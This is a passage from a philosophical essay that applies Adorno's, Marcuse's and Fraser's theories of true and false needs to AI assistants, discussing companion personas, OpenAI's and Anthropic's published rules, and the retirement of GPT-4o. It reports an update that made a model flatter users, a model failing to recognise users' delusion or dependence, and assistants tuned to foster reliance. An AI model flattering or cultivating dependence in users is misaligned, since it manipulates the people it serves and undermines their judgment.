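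Adorno (1942), in *Theses on Need*, denied that a theory could begin by dividing needs into right and wrong. He argued that we can't call natural needs true and acquired ones false, because society shapes even hunger. A hungry person needs food she can eat without disgust, and what disgusts her depends on the society she grew up in. Dividing needs into deep and superficial doesn't help either, he thought, because the big companies had long since taken over both. In his view, a Beethoven symphony under Toscanini, the most famous conductor in America, was no better than a decent entertainment film.

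Adorno also thought nobody could neatly separate what is human in a need from what results from repression. Nevasto (2019), in *The Concept of Need in the Thought of Theodor Adorno*, calls this the "indistinguishability thesis" and points out that if people in a class society can't tell genuine needs from false ones, it is hard to see how Adorno can accuse that society of falsifying needs.

His solution was to begin with needs that contradict themselves. He wrote that so-called superficial needs are wrong because the satisfaction they aim at leaves them unfulfilled. Work exhausts people and makes them want to escape, but the escape available to them repeats the routine of work, so they soon need to escape again.

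A castaway who drinks seawater is in a similar position. His thirst is real and the water feels like relief, but it leaves him thirstier. Someone can warn him without a theory of good drinks, because seawater fails to quench the thirst he drank it for. This answers the sceptic, because the critic judges the product only by the person's own want and finds that the product doesn't satisfy it.

The philosopher Fabian Freyenhagen defends a broader version of this idea in *Adorno's Practical Philosophy* (2013). He argues that people can know what is bad, and have enough reason to oppose it, without knowing what a good life or a good society would be. A patient with toothache knows that something is wrong without any conception of perfect health. This fits Dumbadze's reading of the theses, in which Adorno gives up the idea of unchanging natural needs but still holds that suffering is bodily.

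The defence is convincing for pain and hunger, which are plainly bad. It is less convincing for milder complaints, because reasonable people can disagree about whether an evening with a chatbot is bad at all. Knowing only what is wrong can also leave people unsure what to do. *Adorno's Politics* (Freyenhagen, 2014) describes how Adorno inspired much of the German student movement and then came into conflict with it. As early as 1964, activists complained of a gap between his analysis and his actions.

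The main weakness of the self-defeat test is that somebody has to say what a need aims at. If a tired nurse watches a film, it succeeds if she wants two hours without thinking about the ward, but fails if she really wants a life that doesn't exhaust her. Adorno assumed something like the second aim, and a critic who does the same reintroduces an outside standard. It would be safer to ask the nurse beforehand what she hopes to get from the film and check afterwards whether she got it.

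In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, some users kept wanting to use their AI assistants after their liking for them had faded. This is a self-defeating need only if the users wanted enjoyment. A man may visit a dying friend more and more often while enjoying the visits less, without defeating his purpose. The want to be understood is a better candidate from the same trial, because participants felt less understood even as they found it harder to say goodbye.

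Even this doesn't quite match the seawater, which makes the drinker thirstier. An assistant that merely stops satisfying people is more like a dull film. For the seawater comparison to hold, researchers would have to show that a warm assistant leaves its users feeling less understood in general, or lonelier, and so more in need of it. The trial found no such effect on loneliness, but Ibrahim and colleagues did measure a small loss of satisfaction with other people, which comes closer.

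The retired man started talking to the persona because he wanted company. If the conversations lift his spirits and he rings his daughter, they have worked. If each evening leaves him a little less able to put up with people who interrupt him and forget what he said, he will have fewer people to talk to and more reason to talk to the persona. His want would then be self-defeating, even if he felt no revulsion at its history.

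Whether the assistant gives the office worker what she wants depends on the email. When she reschedules a meeting, she wants the meeting moved, and the assistant does that perfectly. When she apologises to a friend, she may want him to see that she has taken trouble over it, and an apology generated in ten seconds only looks as if she has. If she also hoped her polished messages would stand out for their care, they might no longer do so once all her colleagues used the same assistant.

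The programmer wants software that works and gets it. But suppose she started using the assistant so that she could leave at five, and her firm responded by doubling her workload, which took up the time she had saved. That would be close to what Adorno had in mind, since he traced self-defeating needs to the way society organises work.

Adorno did not want anyone to forbid such needs. He expected them to change once production served people's needs directly, including the ones capitalism had created. He wrote, "The better the soup, the more pleasurable the rejection of Lamarr," referring to a brand of soup he thought bad and a film star he disliked. He was writing about a society without classes, but the idea suggests that a town could now offer lonely residents regular company, such as a shared lunch three times a week, and see whether they lose interest in their AI personas. Residents who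 lost interest were probably using the persona as a substitute for company, while those who came to every lunch and kept using it presumably liked it for itself.

### Deciding in public

Adorno rejected the idea of official boards that classify needs. He imagined one deciding that man does not live by bread alone and replacing part of a meagre bread ration with Gershwin records. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser starts from a similar suspicion but concludes that the people concerned should interpret their needs themselves.

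Few people would deny that the homeless need shelter, but they disagree about what kind, where, and on what conditions. Feldman explains in *Needs* that Fraser calls the general claim "thin" and the more specific ones "thick". By Feldman's account, Fraser saw welfare bureaucracies deciding the thick questions for claimants, making them describe their lives in official categories, and offering them therapy for problems that society had caused.

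In the conclusion to *The Struggle over Needs*, Fraser (1989) gives two criteria for telling better interpretations of needs from worse ones. An interpretation is better if people reached it through a more inclusive and equal discussion. It is also better if accepting it wouldn't put some groups at a disadvantage to others. The second criterion matters because an open discussion can still lead to an agreement that suits only the majority.

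To tell true needs from false, the political theorist Lawrence Hamilton proposes district assemblies where citizens would evaluate their needs, a system of councils, and a vote on the constitution every ten years. He believes people have true interests, but that finding them requires exercising judgment with others. His critics worry about the role he gives government. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Political Philosophy of Needs* quotes him describing a "state of needs" that would ultimately decide when and how to act on what citizens had disclosed. *The Utopianism of Hamilton's state of needs* objects that this requires remarkable confidence in what a state can know and how well it will behave.

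In 2023 Robin Celikates, Rahel Jaeggi, Daniel Loick and Christian Schmidt revived the 1942 debate with "11 Theses on Needs", published on a website run from Berlin's Humboldt University. As Kuppe summarises them, the theses describe needs as extremely variable and open to shaping. A general definition of basic needs, such as air and a certain number of calories, therefore gives no basis for criticism, while a more specific one is open to dispute. The four conclude that everyone should take part, freely and equally, in the processes that form needs.

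Schmidt (2024), in *Right Here, Right Now*, defends public argument about needs against leaving the question to markets or experts. If a society treats wants as facts that nobody may criticise, he argues, which wants it satisfies depends on spending power. If it leaves the question to specialists in human nature, people also lose their say. He points to campaigns over rents and transport as places where the public already argues about needs, and he doesn't think such argument would treat all wants as equal. He wouldn't count more private jet flights to the island of Sylt as progress, but mobility for everyone might be.

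Kuppe replies that capitalism has no collective process for forming needs, because firms produce for profit and make only goods that people can pay for. Land (2024), in *Wag the Dog*, prefers to start from exploitation at work, which he says all workers suffer, rather than from needs. Praefaktisch's *Politik der Bedürfnisse. Eine Replik* (2023) argues that the theses give up their strongest basis for criticism, because without some account of people as natural beings, a critic can't tell a truly human need from a sense of entitlement to waste resources.

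That last point seems right about extreme cases. A fair assembly that voted to cut off a diabetic's insulin would be wrong about what she needs, and Fraser would probably agree, given her concern for disadvantaged groups. Public argument works better for the thick questions, where facts about the body allow several answers.

A circularity similar to the office worker's also arises here, because the public is made up of the people whose wants are in question, and many of them may use assistants to write their contributions. Unlike a private conversation with an assistant, a debate brings together people with different experiences, but it doesn't protect against an influence that has reached all of them.

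People in a public discussion could ask whether companies should be allowed to tune a persona so that users miss it, or whether the retired man's town should reopen its day centre, but they are unlikely to tell him how to spend his evenings. On Fraser's account, lonely people would have to take part as equals, because officials deciding alone might treat him as a patient and overlook the inadequate bus service that keeps him at home.

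The office worker's taste is mostly her own business too. It would become a public question if her employer began to give lower ratings to staff who wrote without the assistant, or if the assistant kept steering Indian writers towards American subjects, as one did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The programmer's natural forum is her workplace, where she and her colleagues could bargain for time to practise without the assistant and over who is responsible for its mistakes. Nobody can say in advance what they would agree, which is a limitation for a critic who wants to know now whether her need is true.

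### What each ground gives up

| Ground | Retired man and his persona | Office worker and the assistant's prose | Programmer who no longer codes unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Suspect if it crowds out close relationships | No verdict, as a matter of taste | Sound while she can judge the code and earn a living |
| Reflective endorsement | Suspect if he would disown it on learning its history | Sound for most emails, doubtful for apologies | Suspect if she misses the skill and can't recover it |
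| Self-defeat | Suspect if it makes him lonelier | Sound for routine messages, suspect for apologies | Sound for working code, suspect if she wanted shorter days |
| Public interpretation | Open, with lonely people taking part | Private unless others impose the style | Open, for her and her colleagues to bargain over |

None of these grounds is arbitrary in the sceptic's sense, because people can check the reasons for each without sharing the critic's tastes. But each leaves something out as a result.

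The serious harm test is the hardest to dismiss, since even a person who rejects it needs health and autonomy to act on her rejection. It keeps that advantage only if it isn't applied to taste, and most of what Marcuse called false needs is closer to taste than to malnutrition. Reflective endorsement can be used to judge taste, but it provides no basis for a general verdict on a product or for concern about third parties. A critic who uses it has to accept a well-informed user's judgment that she likes what she has.

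The self-defeat test assumes the least about what is good, but it cannot fault a want whose satisfaction brings what the person expected. If the salesman wanted a shiny car and his neighbours' envy, and got both, Adorno's test gives no ground for complaint unless the critic redescribes what the salesman wanted. The test therefore misses the contented customer who worried Marcuse most.

Public interpretation is non-arbitrary in a weaker sense. It rests on the values of equality and inclusion, which Fraser openly accepts, and it provides a way to decide what people need without specifying those needs in advance. A critic who relies on it can't call a fair decision wrong without appealing to one of the other grounds.

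The charge that a need is false is stronger when several grounds support it. If the retired man no longer sees anyone, gets lonelier each month and would be appalled to learn why the persona is so warm, it hardly matters which ground the critic chooses. The case of the programmer who wanted shorter days is harder. She is healthy, employed and able to judge the code, and she might endorse her use of the assistant even though it hasn't shortened her days, so the critic has to specify which failure makes her need false.

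A want that fails one of these tests is a false need in Marcuse's sense only if it also meets his conditions on origin and function. Schmidt likewise reserves the term for a need that keeps people caught in exploitation and oppression. If a man wrote his own companion program as a hobby and became lonelier by using it, his want would be self-defeating, but it would not be a false need, because nobody had imposed it on him.

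## Who may judge what users need

Marcuse thought that manipulated people can't give an answer of their own about what they need, and that no tribunal can justly answer for them. An AI company faces the same dilemma once it admits that user ratings can mislead, as OpenAI did after an April 2025 update made its model flatter users. If the company keeps training for approval, it follows tastes that its own product may have shaped, but if it trains for users' "long-term interests", someone at the company has to decide what those are.

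A government could avoid judging what people need by having no tribunal on needs, but a company that makes an AI assistant can't avoid it. The assistant has to answer a lonely user in some tone, and whoever trains it influences that tone. Companies can still choose how much to decide themselves and how much to leave to users.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defines success by whether people leave "having done what you came for", rather than by time spent or clicks. By this standard the user sets the goal, and the company only has to check whether she reached it. That works well for someone who wants her lab results explained. But OpenAI also looks at whether people return each day, week or month, which it takes to show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People also return to things they can't stop using, and counting return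 visits doesn't distinguish those from things they find useful.

The same post ends with a different test, whether OpenAI's staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This makes a caring relative the judge. The retired man's daughter might well be reassured that he has ChatGPT to talk to in the evenings, and ring him less often.

A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he worried about people who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)" (Windows Central, *It Makes Me Uneasy*). The words in brackets leave the definition to the user, but if she doesn't know she is being nudged, she can't report it, so somebody else has to notice. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces another of Altman's examples, a user who wants to use ChatGPT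 less and feels unable to. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and others can see a problem without overruling her. Altman went further, and came close to claiming knowledge of users' true needs, when he said that treating adults like adults would sometimes mean pushing back to make sure they get "what they really want" (quoted in TechRadar, *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*).

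OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, leaves most matters of style to users. But the October 2025 version includes a rule, which users can't override, against any relationship that undermines a person's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". Because the rule covers desire as well as capacity, an assistant that caused the retired man to stop wanting to see people would break it even if he was content. OpenAI is applying something like Doyal and Gough's criterion of serious harm, since their list of needs includes close relationships. The rule is easier to defend than a verdict on taste, though OpenAI has to decide when a relationship with an assistant breaks it.

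The *Model Spec* also includes a default view of human nature. Without evidence to the contrary, the assistant should assume that users lean weakly towards "self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth" and the flourishing of humanity. Marcuse would have approved of most of these aims, but OpenAI, unlike him, lets a user's instructions override the assumption.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Somebody has to decide which time is beneficial. OpenAI says it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", but it accepts that deciding what is helpful and safe depends on values. Any employee can propose a change to the rules and the public can comment, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

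OpenAI has turned to clinicians for help with distress and dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with an October 2025 update that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. According to Search Engine Journal, the company's definition covers signs of "unhealthy attachment" that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life. Psychiatrists are trained to recognise delusions and to tell when a patient has stopped coping, but that training doesn't settle whether four evenings a week with a persona is too many for someone who is coping.

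Anthropic comes closest to reflective endorsement. In the new constitution it published for Claude in 2026, which it says "directly shapes Claude's behavior", Anthropic tells Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the person, and treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. This puts the user's judgment first, but she usually hasn't made that judgment, so the model has to guess it from a conversation. Sharma and colleagues give a reason for caution about such guesses. They regard values as something "each person must discover for themselves", and warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments, however well meant, may disempower the user.

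### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI had to act on these questions when it withdrew GPT-4o, the model in the flattering update. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Most users lost access without warning, and complaints spread under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman had promised by that Sunday to bring the model back, and that he called it a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on in their work.

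GPT-4o returned for paying subscribers, but they didn't always get it when they chose it. Wu reports that in September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model mid-conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February, giving individual subscribers about two weeks' notice. OpenAI says business and education customers kept the model inside their custom assistants for another seven weeks.

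OpenAI (2026) said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people used. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now offered what people had liked about it, with a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The announcement doesn't give the total number of users, but if it was the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite for 2025, 0.1% would be 800,000 people.

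The figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had made another model the default and restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, so most users couldn't choose it. This is retroactive need in reverse, since OpenAI helped to reduce demand for the model and then cited the low demand as a reason to withdraw it. Many people had doubtless switched because they preferred the newer models, but the percentage doesn't show how many.

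*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used it as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice a huge blow.

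Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages, dated up to March 2026, and used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify them. A post could count under two headings. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Both studies include only people who used the hashtag, and Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts, so they show why people protested but not what most former users felt.

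### A dependence ended or a need overruled

OpenAI's defenders can argue that by retiring GPT-4o, the company ended a dependence it had helped to create. GPT-4o's manner came from OpenAI's training, and the company had acknowledged in August 2025 that the model sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also reports one researcher's warning that a model trained for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, the protest arose partly from the dependence itself.

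The warning may be sound, but relying on it is dangerous because it turns every objection from users into a reason to ignore them. Their distress at losing something also doesn't show whether their need for it was true or false, since Marcuse expected the loss of an imposed need to feel almost fatal, and the loss of a true one might feel the same.

The other reading is that OpenAI overruled a real need. People need company and support, and some protesters said they had got both from GPT-4o during anxiety or depression. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber told Fortune (2026) that attachment to chatbots was unsurprising, because humans evolved to form bonds and have long formed them with dogs too. But someone can need support without needing it from one model, just as the woman in the suburb needs a way to get to work but not a particular car. This reading is strongest for people who lost support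 and found no substitute, and neither study shows how many there were.

Both readings could be true of the same person. Suppose a clinic gives a man a crutch he doesn't need, and after a year his leg has weakened. The clinic created the need, but he will still fall if somebody takes the crutch away overnight. A company that has made people dependent may have good reason to end the dependence, but because it caused the dependence, it also owes them time and help. On this view, OpenAI's worst mistake was the sudden removal in August 2025, whether the need was true or false.

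OpenAI's stated reasons for the final retirement fit neither reading very well. The company did not call the desire for warmth false, and it offered the same people warmth from a newer model, which would be an odd way to treat a harmful dependence. The decision is easy to understand as a product retirement, but it was not a judgment about what the users needed.

A survey of former users six months later could have helped decide between the readings. The first would look more plausible if most of them had found other support and were glad of the change, and the second if many had gone without. Contentment with the new model would be weak evidence by itself, since they might just have got used to it.

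Many protesters objected mainly to having no say. One compared OpenAI to a tyrant parent who takes away a child's plate and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" Lai found that 28% of posts mentioning a loss of choice also spoke of rights or consent, compared with 15% of other posts. The two groups showed no clear difference in language about grief or betrayal. Among the posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about rights, but there were only 31 such posts.

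### What shaped acceptance can authorise

The claim that an assistant's values are legitimate because users accept them assumes that acceptance shows independent agreement. Acceptance is weaker evidence of such agreement if users would probably have accepted the values anyway.

Let $A$ be the finding that a user accepts the assistant's values, and $E$ the claim that she would still endorse them after learning how she came to accept them and considering alternatives. Bayes' rule gives

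$$\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(\text{not } E \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(A \mid \text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the two possibilities start out equally likely, and that 90% of people who would endorse the values accept them, compared with 30% of those who wouldn't. The first fraction on the right is then 3, and learning that the user accepts the values raises the probability of endorsement from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that a year with the assistant raises the acceptance rate among those who wouldn't endorse the values from 30% to 75%. The fraction falls to 1.2, and learning that the user accepts the values raises the probability of endorsement only to about 55%.

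In this example, acceptance shaped by the assistant still slightly supports the company's case. It would be no evidence for the values if both groups accepted them equally often, but even then it wouldn't show that the values were bad, since an assistant that taught people to prize honesty would also have shaped their acceptance.

A defender might object that consent is an act, not evidence. A woman who signs a contract is bound because she signed, whatever formed her wishes. But people are wary of consent when the person who benefits has helped to produce it. If an old man leaves his house to the carer who helped him write his will, a court may look for evidence that the wish was really his. The carer may still deserve the house, and a nephew who questions the will doesn't gain the right to decide who inherits.

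Critics can show that an AI company needs better evidence of consent, but this doesn't give them the right to choose its values. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic tie the undefined ethical terms in its constitution to human rights law, a standard that belongs to neither side. Human rights law has more authority than a critic's taste, but it offers little guidance on how warm an assistant should be.

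The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a stricter rule, which he named the critical theory principle after the Frankfurt School. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. An assistant can't coerce people as a state can, so the principle applies to it only loosely. If an assistant has helped produce its users' acceptance of it, giving that acceptance less weight is more reasonable than ignoring it.

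The most serious reply is that institutions help produce all political acceptance. Schools teach children to respect the constitution they live under, and few of them would have arrived at parliamentary democracy on their own. Marcuse himself thought society had always preconditioned people's needs. If such influence alone made acceptance worthless, no government could ever have been legitimate.

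This reply defeats the broad claim, so a critic has to say what makes some cases worse. A case is worse if the party seeking authority controls the influence and nobody else can correct it. A school may teach respect for parliament, but its pupils will also meet parents, newspapers and opposition parties. A case is also worse if people's acceptance depends on their not noticing how it arose. Many adults know that school made them patriotic and stay patriotic. Platformer reports that about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco in August 2025 for Anthropic's retired Claude 3 models, where one mourner said, "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet." The speaker recognized the influence and didn't disown it. It also matters whether people can withdraw their acceptance later, as voters can at the next election.

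By these criteria, AI companies are not the worst case. OpenAI publishes its rules, rivals compete with it, and its critics are easy to find. The protest suggests that shaping people's wants doesn't reliably win their consent, because users who had become attached to the model turned against the company. The more worrying features are those users can't easily see or compare, such as a gradual change in tone or the effect of their own ratings on the responses everyone else receives. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, hardly anyone noticed the chatbot's choice of words.

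### Remedies that appoint no judge

A company can weaken its own influence on users' answers about what they need without anyone else deciding for them. The simplest way is to let users set the assistant's manner, as OpenAI now does with its controls for warmth. But a user may not know what she wants on the first day, and after a year the assistant will have helped to form her tastes. OpenAI already has a partial solution in its rules on truthfulness and objectivity, which change only if the user explicitly asks, whereas tone can shift with the context. If OpenAI applied the same restriction to warmth, the assistant would become warmer only when the user explicitly asked.

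Asking for ratings later would detect approval that fades, as approval of the warm assistants did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but it would not correct for tastes that have adapted.

Time away from a product deals with adaptation more directly. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. On average they felt slightly better, and they used Facebook less even after the payments stopped. That doesn't prove their earlier use met no need, since a month away can also break a good habit, such as practising the piano. But people who have just lived without a product are better placed to say what it gives them. ChatGPT's reminder during long sessions, a pop-up with "Keep chatting" as one of its two buttons, interrupts use too briefly to show them this. A month away might make the retired man miserable, so it should be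 voluntary and begin with something else to do in the evenings.

If users could easily leave an assistant, their staying would be better evidence that they approve of it. Lai suggests archives, continued access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Lai also describes research by Jaime Banks, who found that some users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, tried to recreate their companions on other services. This made sense only to people who thought of the companion as something that could move between services. In Wu's collection, 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives. Platformer argued that companies should give at least several months' notice before removing a model. That would have given GPT-4o's users time to try other models while they could still compare them with GPT-4o. Easier exit would do little for contented users who never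 think of leaving.

Reflective endorsement depends on disclosure, because a user can't consider how a want arose if she has no way to find out. Outsiders can already check an assistant's behaviour against its maker's published rules, using methods such as *SpecEval* (2025) or the test suite OpenAI has released. But OpenAI states that its published rules, the *Model Spec*, are not a full account of how it trains its models. Disclosing which signals a company trains on and how much each one counts would be more useful. A company that chose a warmer version of its assistant because more people came back the next day could say so in the release notes.

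Public deliberation could decide questions that individuals can't, such as whether companies may use return visits as a training signal, or how much notice they must give users before retiring a model. OpenAI says that public comments have led to many changes in its rules, but its staff choose which suggestions to adopt. An outside panel with a fixed remit would be more independent, provided that it included both people who had been attached to GPT-4o and people who found the attachment absurd. It would make rules only for companies, so the retired man could keep talking to his persona without the panel's permission.
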